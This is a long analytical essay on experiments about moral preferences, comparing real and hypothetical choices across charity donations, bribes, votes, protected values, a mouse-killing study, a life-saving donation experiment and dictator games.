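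Chen and Schonger's participants were nowhere near this sensitive. Her gift doubles whenever the probability halves, while the online workers' average gift rose by only half when the probability fell by a factor of 100. To fit their data, Chen and Schonger use a duty with a target. People feel they ought to give a certain share *t*, and falling short bothers them more the further they fall. With *c* for the strength of that feeling and *d* now a share of the money, they maximize

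p(1 − d) − c(t − d)²

and so give *t* − *p*/(2*c*). The estimated target online is 25%. On this model people think they should give about a quarter, do so when it is almost free, and give about 18% when it isn't. That matches the two ends of the data fairly well. It also makes the temptation look mild, since the workers gave up most of what they thought they owed even when the decision was sure to count.

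The second example involves refusing money. Someone offers a man a bribe of *m* pounds. If the deal goes through, it will cause harm that he would pay *h* to avoid. Refusing is also worth *D* to him in itself, even if the deal would have fallen through anyway. He refuses as long as

D ≥ p(m − h)

so his switching price is *h* + *D*/*p*. Suppose *h* is £10 and *D* is £5, and he faces a list of offers that stops at £200.

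| Chance that the choice counts | Switching price | Behavior on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £15 | takes every offer above £15 |
| 0.1 | £60 | takes every offer above £60 |
| 0.01 | £510 | refuses everything |

The man's values are the same in all three rows, but his principle adds £5 to his price when the choice is certain to count and £500 when it has a 1% chance of counting. In the last row he is indistinguishable from someone with lexical priority, although he would give up his principle for £16 if the choice were certain to count. An experimenter who saves money by paying only one participant in ten puts him in the middle row, where the chance is 10%.

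A gap between nearly hypothetical and real choices can therefore count against lexical priority. Someone who puts the principle first refuses £200 in every row. If refusals become rarer as the choice becomes more likely to count, at least some of the people who refused at 1% were weighing the principle against the money, and refused because they were unlikely to have to give up the £200.

The argument assumes that people believe the probabilities and answer as carefully at 1% as at 100%. It also assumes that groups facing different probabilities are alike, which random assignment ensures on average. Other aspects of answering, such as who will see the answer, must not become more or less important as the probability changes. The duty must also concern the decision itself, so that it requires the same thing at every probability.

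The last assumption may be wrong, because people can hold absolute rules about risk. A man might refuse to take more than a 5% chance of hurting someone, however much he was paid, and ignore smaller chances. His choices depend on the probability even though he never trades his rule for money. But he would refuse when the choice is certain to count and give in when it almost certainly won't, which is the opposite of what the man with the bribe does. Such rules would make the pattern Chen and Schonger found harder to detect, so they are a poor explanation of it.

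### What this implies for price lists

On a price list with 21 rows, each row has a 1/21 chance of being carried out. If the man offered the bribe got his £5 of satisfaction from every refusal, even on rows that weren't drawn, his switching price would be £115, compared with £15 for a single offer that was certain to be carried out. Chen and Schonger conclude that experiments which draw one choice at random can make people look more moral than they are.

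The shock experiments suggest that this is often not a serious problem. Crockett's deciders wanted about £1.50 to give a stranger three extra shocks. If they had allowed for the roughly 1-in-150 chance that any one choice would count, *D*/*p* could have been no more than £1.50, so refusing could have been worth at most a penny to them in itself. They may have cared that little, but more likely they treated each choice as if it would count, as the designers of such experiments hope. People may well be less affected by a chance they have to work out for themselves across a long series of choices than by one printed next to the only decision they make.

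### Other reasons to give more

The most interesting rival explanation Chen and Schonger considered is that people care about fairness on average. A participant who wants the charity to receive 5 francs in expectation might write a bigger number when her envelope is less likely to count, and her choices would look the same as those of someone acting from duty.

The fixed payment *k* is there to tell the two apart. Suppose a participant wants the charity to receive 5 francs on average. If the charity gets nothing from a shredded envelope, she has to give more when her donation has only a 3/16 chance of being carried out. If the charity gets all 20 francs from a shredded envelope, it already receives more than 16 francs on average at those odds, so she has no reason to give anything. The table compares this hypothetical participant's gifts with the average gifts in the laboratory.

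| Charity's share if shredded | Aiming for 5 francs, chance 15/16 | Aiming for 5 francs, chance 3/16 | Actual gift, chance 15/16 | Actual gift, chance 3/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 100% | 28% | 40% |
| Everything | 20% | 0% | 20% | 34% |

She matches the 15/16 columns almost perfectly, by luck, but is far off in the bottom row at 3/16, where real participants became more generous instead of giving up. The four groups averaged fewer than 20 envelopes each, so this mismatch alone would not be decisive. But the online workers also gave more at lower probabilities under both versions, with slopes of about 7 and 6 points. Neither slope is significant on its own, though a strong reversal in the second would very likely have shown up.

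People may also think less about a decision that is unlikely to matter, and fall back on a generous rule of thumb such as splitting the money in half. If so, they should decide faster when the probability is low. In the laboratory, they took about the same time at low and high probabilities, and those who took longer did not give less. The online times are less helpful because they cover the whole session of about 21 minutes, including typing, but people whose decisions were certain to count took less time, if anything. This is evidence against laziness, although someone can spend a minute on a decision without taking it very seriously.

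Self-image is harder to dismiss. A person who writes a large number in an envelope can feel generous, and the expected cost is low when the donation has only a 3/16 chance of being carried out. The 4 ln *d* term in the first example could equally represent this pleasure or a sense of duty. Chen and Schonger argue that self-image and duty are conceptually different, because economists usually model self-image as ego or as an investment in one's future conduct. They may be right, but their experiments have no treatment that separates the two.

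Grossman (2015), in *Self-signaling and social-signaling in giving*, tested the self-image account, which predicts that people who want to prove their generosity to themselves will give more when their choice is less likely to count. He found little evidence of this and more evidence that people cared what others would think. The result weakens a rival to Chen and Schonger's duty account, but duty leads to the same prediction, so Grossman probably found no sign of duty either. Chen and Schonger point out that Grossman did not shred any decisions and that his participants were recipients as well as givers. Those differences might explain the conflicting results, or the effect might be small and unreliable.

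Whether *D* is duty or vanity hardly matters for the question of lexical priority, because either way the person gives up some of it when the money becomes real. But anyone who wants to conclude that people have a conscience that works in complete privacy needs to know which it is.

The wish to impress the experimenter is a problem only in the online experiment. In Zurich, the experimenters read a decision only if it counted, so the chance of getting credit for a generous gift fell along with the chance of having to pay for it, and the theorem still applied. The online workers knew that researchers would see their choices either way. Chen and Schonger suggest that a strong wish to look good would make people respond less to the probability. That is right if the wish outweighs everything else, but a moderate wish would work exactly like *D* and make the response larger. The Zurich experiment,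 with its 71 envelopes, is therefore cleaner. The online experiment is more precise, but the wish to look good could produce its result without any sense of duty.

Other experiments with uncertain gifts have found the opposite pattern. Chen and Schonger (2016), in an earlier version of *Social Preferences or Sacred Values?*, discuss psychological studies in which people made the same sacrifice whether or not their help arrived. Generosity fell as the chance of success fell, which makes sense because only the expected benefit shrank. They also discuss an experiment by Andreoni and Bernheim in which the recipients sat in the same room. People gave less when chance was more likely to decide the outcome, since a recipient who got little could not tell whom to blame. These results don't contradict the theorem, but they show how easily a change in design can reverse the effect of the same probability.

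### Votes that almost never count

Voting is a natural example of a choice that will probably have no effect. Suppose a voter would gain £1,000 from a tax cut she considers unjust, and her vote has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the result. Voting for the tax cut gains her a penny on average. If voting with her conscience is worth two pence to her, she votes against the tax cut, although she would take the £1,000 if the decision were hers alone.

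Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009), in *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, build a theory on this. They argue that the option voters regard as morally better is more likely to win a large election than a small one, even if both electorates have the same preferences. In their theory, voters get an "expressive" payoff from the act of voting ethically, whatever the result. As the chance of casting the deciding vote falls, this payoff matters more relative to self-interest. People with little to gain from expressing themselves also stay at home, so those who still vote are increasingly the ones who care most about doing the right thing. The paper's experimental results fit the theory.

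Shayo and Harel (2012), in *Non-consequentialist voting*, also varied the chance of casting the deciding vote while keeping the rest of the decision the same. They estimate that at least 12.5% of their participants cared about how they voted apart from any effect on the outcome. This is close to the minimum estimates of 9% and 13% from the donation experiments, but the true shares could be quite different. Borah (2019), in *Voting Expressively*, attributes the same sort of behavior to how people assess risky prospects for themselves and others when they want to see their own choices as moral, rather than simply adding a payoff for the act. If he is right, the pattern is real but a fixed *D* does not describe it correctly.

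A fixed *D* does not fit group decisions well in any case. Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021), in *Moral transgressions by groups*, had groups of three vote on whether to do something immoral. The more votes the transgression needed, the more often people voted for it, even when their own vote would decide the outcome. Feess and colleagues attribute this to shared guilt. Each person seems to feel less responsible when others have to agree, so *D* shrinks.

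In Prolific's interview *Voting and (im)moral behavior*, the researcher Kajsa Hansson describes a study in which people could take money out of a charitable donation, either alone or by simple majority vote in groups of five. Voting made them behave very slightly better. Perhaps voting reduced both the money people expected to lose by acting on principle and the guilt they felt about taking it, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

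A similar pattern appears in bone marrow registries, where signing up rarely leads to surgery. Chen and Schonger cite work by Bergstrom and colleagues on ethnic groups in the United States, which differ in how often registered donors are asked to donate. People in groups with a 0.1% chance of being asked were 3.5 times as likely to register as people in groups with a 0.3% chance. This fits the idea that people are more willing to accept a moral duty when they are unlikely to have to carry it out. But ethnic groups differ in many other ways, and volunteers can still back out, so this is much weaker evidence than an experiment.

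### When the chance is zero

The theorem holds for any positive probability, however small, but not for zero. At *p* = 0 the first term of V(d) vanishes, so someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to prefer one answer to another. She could say she would give away everything, just to be agreeable, and then keep it all when the money arrived. If a person chooses differently at a 1% probability than at 100%, that is evidence that she cares about something besides outcomes, but a difference between her answers on a questionnaire and her choices with real money is not.

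The duty formula also fails when the probability *p* is zero. *D*/*p* grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so anyone with any sense of duty should refuse every imaginary bribe. But many people answering Contreras-Huerta's online questions accepted imaginary money for imaginary shocks, and those in the near-real version of the £20 experiment kept about as much as people with a real note. Presumably they were trying to say what they would do if the choice counted, which meant imagining a probability of 1.

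Someone filling in a sheet with a 1% chance of counting is still making a decision, and she can enjoy making a generous one. A person answering a hypothetical questionnaire is only describing what she would decide. Whether she enjoys a generous answer in the same way probably depends on how the question is asked and how honest she is with herself. Chen and Schonger's lowest probability was 1%, and they had no group that made a purely hypothetical donation, so their experiments don't show whether generosity would have risen further or fallen if the donation had been purely hypothetical.

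## Real offers for things people say have no price

Chen and Schonger's participants put a figure on their duty to give whenever they filled in a sheet, but on other subjects people say that no figure would be high enough. The Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale is an online questionnaire that lists 26 acts, such as kicking a dog in the head or renouncing one's citizenship. Respondents say how much money they would need to do each one, assuming that the payment is secret, that nothing bad will happen to them afterwards, and that they cannot use the money to make up for what they did. The possible answers rise in steps from $0 to a million dollars, and the last is "never for any amount of money".

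The psychologists behind the scale mostly treated these answers as steps from 1 to 8, so "never" counted as one step above a million dollars, just as a million counted as one step above $100,000. They found the same patterns when they counted refusals instead, but nobody who ticked "never" had to turn down any money.

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members must not trade it for ordinary goods or even compare the two. They add in a footnote that this describes what people profess, and that their actual choices may differ.

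They also showed why people might want to profess it. In one experiment, 228 participants judged Robert, a hospital director. In one version, he could spend $1 million either on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on things like equipment and doctors' salaries. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' outrage averaged 5.7 when he thought for a long time and then chose the equipment and salaries. It averaged 1.5 when he saved the boy at once, but 3.4 when he saved the boy after long thought. In another version, Robert had one liver and two dying boys, and participants were less outraged when he thought for a long time.

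So onlookers blame someone for even considering the price of a child's life. A person who answers "a million dollars" on a questionnaire has visibly considered a price, so "never" is the safer answer if anyone might judge her. But what counts as unthinkable depends on the audience. In another of the experiments, liberal, conservative and socialist student activists were outraged by the sale of organs, votes or adoption rights, while libertarians hardly minded.

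### How absolute the statements are

Other psychologists call these "protected values". Baron and Spranca, in *Protected Values* (1997), proposed that they express absolute rules about actions rather than consequences. This makes it more plausible that people hold them. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues point out that someone who gave an outcome infinite value should spend all their time and money on it, which hardly anyone does. A rule against selling one's vote is much easier to follow, because it only requires a person not to sell it.

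Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tried to talk people out of such rules. In interviews, 50 students in Philadelphia considered 13 actions and said whether each would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. On average, they called 57% of the actions unacceptable however great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to think of a benefit that would justify each of these actions, and they thought of one for about half. For example, 69% of the students who had said that nothing could justify cutting down an old-growth forest thought of something that could.

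Yet the students withdrew only about 10% of their absolute statements. Most students who had just found an exception to their own rule still endorsed the rule. Perhaps they thought the exception too far-fetched to count, or took "never" to mean that they objected very strongly.

People still give some of these answers when they have milder options. In a second questionnaire, Baron and Leshner let people say that an action was acceptable if it saved a life, or that it was wrong as a general rule but with exceptions. For 38% of the actions, people still said they could not imagine any situation that would justify the action.

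In a later experiment with proper controls, some participants had to look for exceptions to four of eight items but not to the other four. The share of items they considered absolutely protected fell from 48% to 34% where they had looked for exceptions and barely changed where they had not (46% and 47%). People can evidently relax an absolute rule after brief thought, but they don't reconsider other rules unless someone asks them to.

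Baron and Leshner also made the harm less likely. People imagined being officials who had to approve or reject a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from a few stomach aches to the extinction of several species. The table shows how often they approved the wheat when its benefits were certain, split by whether they had said such a harm was acceptable only at zero risk (or not even then).

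| Chance of the harm | No absolute rule | Absolute rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Someone who gives lexical priority to avoiding the harm should reject the wheat in every row. People with an absolute rule were much stricter than the others, but they became less strict as the risk fell, as someone with a high price would. They may have treated one chance in ten million as zero, which would be consistent with an absolute rule. So Baron and Leshner ran another experiment that also varied the number of dolphins killed, paintings ruined and so on, from 1 to 125. People with absolute rules were about as sensitive to the number as everyone else, even though an absolute rule would forbid the harm whatever the number.

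Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". They also say that their results do not show how people behave, because every answer was hypothetical. In their view, a person who breaks a professed rule may still sincerely hold it, and may regret the lapse instead of revising the value. This also applies to every experiment with real money. Someone who takes €100 did not follow the rule in that choice, but may still wish they had.

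### A signature and a mouse

*The price of your soul*, the brain-imaging study of sacred values, also made real offers. Gregory Berns and colleagues had participants choose between opposite statements about themselves, some as trivial as whether they drank tea and others about God or abortion. Afterwards, participants could earn up to $100 per statement by signing a document that said the opposite of what they had chosen. For each statement, they could either name their price in an auction similar to Becker, DeGroot and Marschak's procedure or keep the statement out of the auction.

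Signing such a document hurts nobody and commits the signer to nothing, so a person who cares only about outcomes should do it for a few dollars. Berns and colleagues treated the statements that people withheld as sacred. These statements were associated with activity in brain regions that researchers link to judging right and wrong and to retrieving rules, rather than in regions linked to reward, which fits the idea that people were following a rule. But the auction stopped at $100, so someone who would have signed for $150 also had reason to withhold the statement.

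In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech let participants choose between saving a healthy young laboratory mouse and taking €10 and having the experimenters kill it with gas. The mice were surplus animals that a laboratory would otherwise have killed, so the experiment saved some of them.

Falk and Szech offered people €10 to let a mouse be killed, and 46% of those who decided alone accepted. In a separate condition, a seller and a buyer could bargain over money they would receive only if the mouse died, and 72% of sellers agreed to a deal for €10 or less. Falk and Szech also offered rising sums to people who decided alone. The offer had to reach nearly €50 before about as many of them accepted as when sellers bargained with buyers.

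Roughly half of the people who would refuse €10 for the mouse seem to have a price below €50. This estimate is tentative because it compares groups who faced different procedures. Still, more than a quarter refused almost €50 in real money to spare an animal they would never see again.

### A life for €100

The stakes were higher in Bénabou and colleagues' Bonn experiment, where participants chose between cash and a €350 donation expected to save a life. The experiment also tested whether real choices depend on how the experimenter asks. The 697 participants, mostly students, read about tuberculosis and the charity, could check the information on a website, and had to answer comprehension questions. About half then faced a single offer of €100. The others filled in the 21-row price list, whose middle row was €100.

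Within each half, some participants decided in private and others in public. In the private groups, a randomly chosen participant sat out the experiment and handed out sealed envelopes of money in the next room, so that not even the experimenters could match choices to people. In the public groups, participants knew before they chose that they would have to go into a room with a committee of three students. A projector would show their choice on the wall beside another participant's, they would read both aloud, and the committee would rate how moral the choices were.

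These are the shares that gave up €100 to save a life:

| | Single offer | Price list |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 58.8% | 48.3% |
| Observed | 62.5% | 71.9% |

If people cared only about the cash and the patients, all four figures would be the same apart from chance. The single offer produced more donations than the list in private, but fewer under observation. The committee hardly affected people who faced a single offer (a rise of 3.7 points, p = 0.51), but it raised donations on the price list by 23.6 points (p < 0.001).

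### What it costs to look good

Bénabou and colleagues predicted this reversal from a model in which people try to maximize

(ve − c)a + μv̂

Here *a* is 1 if the person chooses the donation and 0 if they take the cash. The good that the donation does is *e*, and *v* is how much the person cares about it, so *ve* is what the donation is worth to them in money. The cash they give up is *c*. The remaining term represents image concerns. An observer who sees the choice forms an opinion, *v̂*, of how much the person cares, and μ (mu) is how much that opinion matters to the person. The observer can also be the same person later on, when they remember what they did but not exactly how they felt.

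The model in *Eliciting Moral Preferences*, a set of conference slides by Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2020), has two types of people, Alice and Bob. The donation is worth €75 to Alice and €50 to Bob. Suppose that there are as many Alices as Bobs, and that being taken for an Alice rather than a Bob is worth €24 to either of them.

Suppose first that there is a single offer of €60. Bob values the cash €10 more than saving a life. But if he alone takes it, everyone will know that he is a Bob. If he refuses along with everyone else, he will look average, halfway between a Bob and an Alice, which is worth €12 to him. He therefore refuses, and the experimenter sees only people who would give up €60 to save a life.

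On the price list, Bob can look like Alice only by copying her answers in all 21 rows, rather than by refusing one offer. If she refuses everything up to €150, copying her would cost Bob about €26 on average compared with answering honestly, which is more than the €24 he would gain from looking like her. So Alice claims about twice her true price, while Bob gives up on copying her and takes the cash from €60 onwards. Bénabou and colleagues call this the discouragement effect, and it explains how a list can produce fewer donations than a single offer.

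Two other effects make it cheaper to look good on a list. Alice refuses everything up to €150 and accepts the five rows above that. The cheap-talk effect occurs if the experimenter draws one of those five rows, because she takes the cash and has sacrificed nothing for her reputation. The cheap-act effect occurs if the experimenter draws a row she refused, because she gives up only the sum in that row, which is €75 on average rather than €150.

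Cheap talk matters less as people claim higher prices, and it doesn't matter at all for someone who refuses every row, because she will have to go through with the donation whichever row is drawn. A bigger problem is that the list lets a person look like someone who would turn down €200 for an expected sacrifice of only €100. Refusing all 21 rows means giving up €100 on average, the same amount a person gives up by refusing a single offer of €100.

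### People with a price who refuse every offer

Suppose that being taken for an Alice is worth €120. If Bob refuses every row, he loses about €57 on average compared with answering honestly. If everyone else refuses every row too, he looks average, which is worth €60 to him, so he also refuses. But refusing a single offer of €200 would cost Bob €150 and Alice €125, more than the €120 the reputation is worth, so neither would refuse. The table gives the share of people who refuse in each case.

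| Value of being taken for an Alice | €60, single offer | €60, on the list | €200, single offer | €200, on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| €24 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| €120 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Everyone in this table weighs costs against benefits and has a true price of €50 or €75. Yet in the last row, a researcher using a price list would find that they all refuse any sum to let a patient die, and might conclude that they follow an absolute rule.

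Each session of the Bonn experiment had about 20 participants, and the experimenters carried out the choices of only one pair. Participants therefore had about a one in ten chance of giving up any money, but their choices affected their image whether or not they were carried out. At those odds, a reputation worth €12 has the same effect as one worth €120 when every choice counts. A sense of duty attached to the decision itself would also have more influence at those odds. The odds were similar in all four groups, so they can't explain the differences between them, but they may have pushed up all four figures.

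### How solid the reversal is

The private groups differed by 10.5 points (p = 0.065) and the observed groups by 9.4 points (p = 0.070). Neither difference is significant at the usual 5% level, and each true difference could be close to zero or as large as about 20 points. Bénabou and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They have firmer evidence that observation raised donations more on the list than with a single offer. The gap was 19.9 points, significant at the 1% level, with a plausible range of about 6 to 34 points.

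The comparison with the university voucher was meant to show that the list itself does not distort answers. Participants chose the voucher 4.5 points more often on the list, a difference small enough to be due to chance, while private participants chose the donation less often on the list. The two gaps differ by 15 points, which is barely statistically significant. This gives the argument some support, but the voucher experiment took place online during the pandemic and nobody had to choose a voucher in front of a committee, so it does little to explain why observed participants gave more on the list.

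The model doesn't predict a reversal at every price. It predicts more donations with a single offer when image concerns are weak enough and more with a list when they are strong enough, but in between, either method can produce more. In the example where being taken for an Alice is worth €24, everyone takes a single offer of €100 while half refuse €100 on the list, the opposite of what happens at €60. The experiment supports the model, but the opposite result in the private groups might not have refuted it. Nobody measured how strong image concerns were in those groups, so Bénabou and colleagues could have said the concerns were moderate.

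In the 2020 slides, Bénabou and colleagues also divided participants into a more and a less altruistic half, based on how willing they said they were to give to good causes and how much of an unexpected €1,000 they said they would donate. In private, 51.2% of the less altruistic half gave up a single offer of €100, but only 32.5% did so on the list. In the more altruistic half, the figures were 66.3% and 63.1%. The discouragement effect implies this difference, since the list should discourage the Bobs and not the Alices. However, the groups had fewer than a hundred people each, and dividing a sample in enough ways will produce some pattern by chance.

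The same figures show that answers to the hypothetical questions about altruism predicted real choices. On the private list, the half of participants who described themselves as more generous were almost twice as likely as the other half to give up €100. The gap between the two halves shrank from about 31 percentage points on the private list to 15 under observation, presumably because the committee gave everyone a reason to be generous. If participants answered these questions after making their choices, some may have described themselves to match what they had just done.

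Other evidence on the effect of being observed is mixed. Strang (2023) found that being observed had only weak positive effects on donations. The Bonn result for single offers was similar, so an audience may matter much less when people face a single offer than when they fill in a list of prices.

### What real money does not fix

Image concerns are a standard explanation for why people exaggerate in questionnaires, and *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) includes hypothetical bias among the effects of caring about one's self-image. The Bonn experiment shows that real money does not remove the problem. All four groups made choices with real consequences about the same charity and the same €100, yet their answers ranged from 48% to 72%. The experiment had no hypothetical group, so it can't show how this spread compares with the difference between hypothetical and real choices.

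In the model, image concerns can raise donations but never lower them. If that is right, the lowest of the four figures, 48.3%, is the closest to what people would do if they didn't care what anyone, including themselves, thought of them. It may still be too high, because even participants in the private condition knew that an anonymous partner would see their choices on a screen, and they could still donate to think well of themselves.

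In private, 26.4% of participants refused every offer up to the maximum of €200, compared with 43.8% when the committee was watching. Participants did not choose their group, so about two in five of those who refused everything in public would probably have accepted some offer in private. Bénabou and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt people who announce that they would never trade a life for money.

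They also describe the 26.4% as an upper bound on the share of "real Kantians", meaning people who would not accept any amount of money. With 178 people in the group, the true share of refusals could be from about 20% to 33%. But the figure is an upper bound only for rules that apply to this choice. Baron and Leshner note that protected values tend to concern what people do, not what they fail to do. A woman could have an absolute rule against killing and still take the €100, since she would only be failing to pay for someone's treatment. Far more people might well refuse any amount of money to kill someone, but no ethics committee would allow a researcher to test this with real offers.

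The number of apparent absolutists also depends on where the list of offers stops. If it had ended at €100, 48.3% of the private participants would have refused every offer. Almost half of those people had accepted by €200, leaving 26.4% of the private participants who still refused. Some of them would surely have accepted €250 or €300, though nobody knows how many.

Refusing €200 shows only that a person values saving a life, on average, at more than €200, which is very little by ordinary standards. Someone who wanted to do as much good as possible per euro would also refuse, because €200 would buy less treatment than the €350 donation. She would accept €350 or more, since she could then pay for the same treatment herself and keep anything left over. The Sacredness Scale avoids this problem because its instructions say that people cannot use the money to make up for what they did, but an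 experimenter who pays in real cash cannot stop them from giving it away. A bigger budget in Bonn would therefore not have revealed much about whether people refuse much larger sums on principle. To find out, researchers would need to offer those sums in exchange for a harm that money cannot undo, such as the death of a particular mouse.

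## Sharing small sums with a stranger

Experiments with mice, patients or electric shocks are expensive, and few researchers have run otherwise identical versions with and without real consequences. The dictator game makes this comparison much easier. An experimenter gives one person, the dictator, some money to divide with an anonymous stranger, who has no say. A dictator who cared only about money would keep all of it, so any giving reflects some other motive, such as kindness, fairness or the wish to look decent.

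The unpaid version of the dictator game can use the same words, sums and response format as the paid one. The written scenario about the £20 note did not match its paid version this closely. However, the game measures a milder tradeoff, because a dictator who keeps everything is only declining to share a windfall, not hurting anyone.

### Mixed results from small groups

As economists expected, Forsythe and colleagues (1994) found that dictators gave significantly less when the money was real. Sefton (1992) used the same design with small payments, and his dictators also gave less than the unpaid dictators in the Forsythe study, which was published later. Amir and colleagues (2012) found that people gave less online when a real dollar was at stake. Ben-Ner and colleagues (2008) found that dictators gave slightly more when the money was real, though the difference could have been due to chance.

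Bühren and Kundt (2015), in *Imagine being a nice guy*, review these results and add their own experiment. They randomly assigned 150 students in Hamburg to real or imaginary money and gave them three decisions, each with an option of 50 cents for each person. The table shows how many chose that option, leaving out one student who fitted none of the researchers' categories.

| Alternative to 50 cents each | Chose 50 cents each, imaginary money | Chose 50 cents each, real money |
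|---|---|---|
| 50 cents for me, nothing for the stranger | 99% | 90% |
| 50 cents for me, €1 for the stranger | 51% | 38% |
| €1 for me, nothing for the stranger | 33% | 20% |

Equality was less popular with real money in all three choices, but for different reasons. In the first, the only motive for rejecting equality is spite, and eight of the 80 paid students rejected it, compared with one of the unpaid students. In the second, more of the paid students rejected equality, which gave the stranger an extra 50 cents at no cost to themselves. Only the third choice involves a temptation, and the share choosing equality fell from 33% to 20%, which could be due to chance.

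Real money therefore seems to have made some students meaner and others kinder. Bühren and Kundt point out that neither generosity nor spite has any material effect when the money is imaginary. Someone who enjoys giving a stranger an extra 50 cents gets nothing from giving an imaginary 50 cents, and may as well pick the option that looks fair.

*Do monetary incentives matter for identifying social preferences?* (Fehr, Senn and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a 2011 analysis in which Christoph Engel pooled more than 100 papers on dictator games and found no significant difference between paid and unpaid dictators. This does not settle whether payment matters, because experimenters who pay may also recruit different people and write different instructions, and either could hide an effect of the money.

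### One pound, then five

The largest direct test is Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024), *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games*. In July 2021 they asked 1,195 people in Britain, recruited through the website Prolific, to divide £1 with another participant in steps of 10p. They randomly assigned people to three groups. They paid everyone in the first group and one person in ten in the second. They paid nobody in the third group and told its members that the payments were hypothetical.

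People gave about 42% on average in all three groups. The estimated difference between the unpaid and fully paid groups was zero, give or take 3 percentage points, so any bias in the average was no more than about 3p.

Although the averages were similar, the distribution of gifts differed. Compared with the fully paid group, the unpaid group had 2.7 percentage points fewer people who gave nothing, 3.1 points fewer who gave everything and 5.7 points more who gave exactly half. If the unpaid group had fewer people at both extremes because they gave half instead, the drop in zero gifts would have raised its average by about 1.4 points and the drop in full gifts would have lowered it by about 1.6, so the two changes would almost have cancelled out. The difference in zero gifts is not statistically significant, but the difference in full gifts is. The unpaid group also had 10 points more people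 who gave within 10p of an equal split, a statistically significant difference.

Unpaid answers were more uniform than paid ones, although Brañas-Garza and colleagues had expected them to be noisier because people might not take the task seriously. Presumably half is the answer that comes to mind when people are asked how they would share an imaginary pound, and those who would give more or less need a reason to bother.

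A later version of the paper reverses part of the conclusion. In June 2025, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 new people. These are the average shares that people gave away:

| Sum to divide | Nobody paid | One in ten paid | Everyone paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | about 42% | about 42% | about 42% |
| £5 | 41% | 42% | 31% |

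With £5 at stake, people who were sure of payment gave significantly less than either of the other groups. Theirs was also the only average that fell from the first experiment to the second, most likely because the stake was larger. The second experiment took place four years later, and its sample was older (45 on average compared with 32) and had fewer women. But if these participants had been less generous in general, all three averages should have fallen.

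### People who do not believe the money is imaginary

The researchers also checked whether their unpaid participants understood that they would not be paid. They gave 299 more people the £5 task without payment, in three wordings, and asked how likely it was that anyone would receive real money. People told to "imagine" the decision put the chance at 40% on average, and only a tenth of them were sure no money was involved. The average was 30% when the instructions called the payments hypothetical, and 10% when they said that, unfortunately, the money was not real.

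This affects much of the earlier literature. Bühren and Kundt, for example, used the word "imagine", so some people in their unpaid group may have thought they had a chance of payment. The published version, *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), suggests that such confusion may be why paid and unpaid groups often look so alike.

They also report that people who felt sure of being paid gave less, as people with real money did. But only 24 people were sure or nearly sure, and the difference was not significant. A bigger problem is that people who read the word "hypothetical" gave an average of £1.64 in this study, while those who read it two weeks earlier, in the main £5 experiment, gave £2.05. This 41p difference is almost as large as the 48p difference between the unpaid and the fully paid group in the main experiment. Perhaps the question about payment, which came just before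 the decision, made people think about real money. If that doesn't explain the difference, samples of 100 vary enough from one fortnight to the next that the £5 result needs repeating.

### Does a one-in-ten chance make people generous?

Chen and Schonger found that people gave more to charity when their decision was less likely to count. The results at £1 seem to contradict this, since people with a one in ten chance of being paid gave the same amount on average as people who were certain to be paid.

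The conflict is smaller than it looks. All participants in the £1 experiment made a decision, but each had only a 50% chance of being the dictator rather than the recipient, so a decision counted about half the time in the fully paid group and about 5% of the time in the one-in-ten group. Chen and Schonger estimate that giving by their online workers drops 7 points as the chance rises from 0 to 1. That implies that the one-in-ten group would give only about 3 points more than the fully paid group, though anything from 1 to 6 points more would fit their data. The one-in-ten group gave 0.6 points less, but the plausible range runs from 3.7 points less to 2.5 points more, which overlaps with the range from Chen and Schonger's data.

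At £5, the one-in-ten group gave 11 points more than the fully paid group, an even larger effect than Chen and Schonger's figures imply. The larger stake could explain why the effect appears only at £5. In Chen and Schonger's model of a duty to give a certain share, the effect should be five times as large at £5 as at £1, provided that falling short bothers people equally whatever the sum. An effect of 11 points at £5 would then correspond to about 2 points at £1, too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment. But this does not explain why Chen and Schonger's workers responded to the chance of payment when they had only 50 cents to divide. They gave a much smaller share than the people on Prolific, and perhaps a few cents mattered more to them.

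Brañas-Garza and colleagues have a simpler explanation. They suspect that people do not treat a one-in-ten chance of £5, worth 50p on average, as real money. This explanation has two problems. First, Chen and Schonger's theorem implies that a smaller chance of payment gives people who care only about outcomes no reason to become more generous. Second, people in another study did respond to sums of this size. In *Bringing It All Back Home*, Janas, Lozano and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 American adults to think of a number from 1 to 10, showed them a random one and offered $20 if the two matched and $10 if not. Honest people would report a match 10% of the time, but 19% of participants reported one when the money was imaginary, and 31% did when they had a one-in-ten chance of being paid. Lying was worth at most $1 on average, and less in practice because only one part of the study could count.

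Other differences in design explain less. The recipients were fellow participants rather than a charity, and an equal split is a more obvious rule between two strangers than between a person and the Red Cross. More than 60% of people gave exactly half of the £1, and someone following that rule may not react to a modest change in the odds. Nobody shredded any decisions, so people could impress the researchers with a gift that never went ahead, but that should have made the one-in-ten group more generous, not less. Grossman's experiment also had no shredder, and its participants were both givers and recipients. The £5 experiment shared both features and found a large effect, so they cannot be enough to prevent one.

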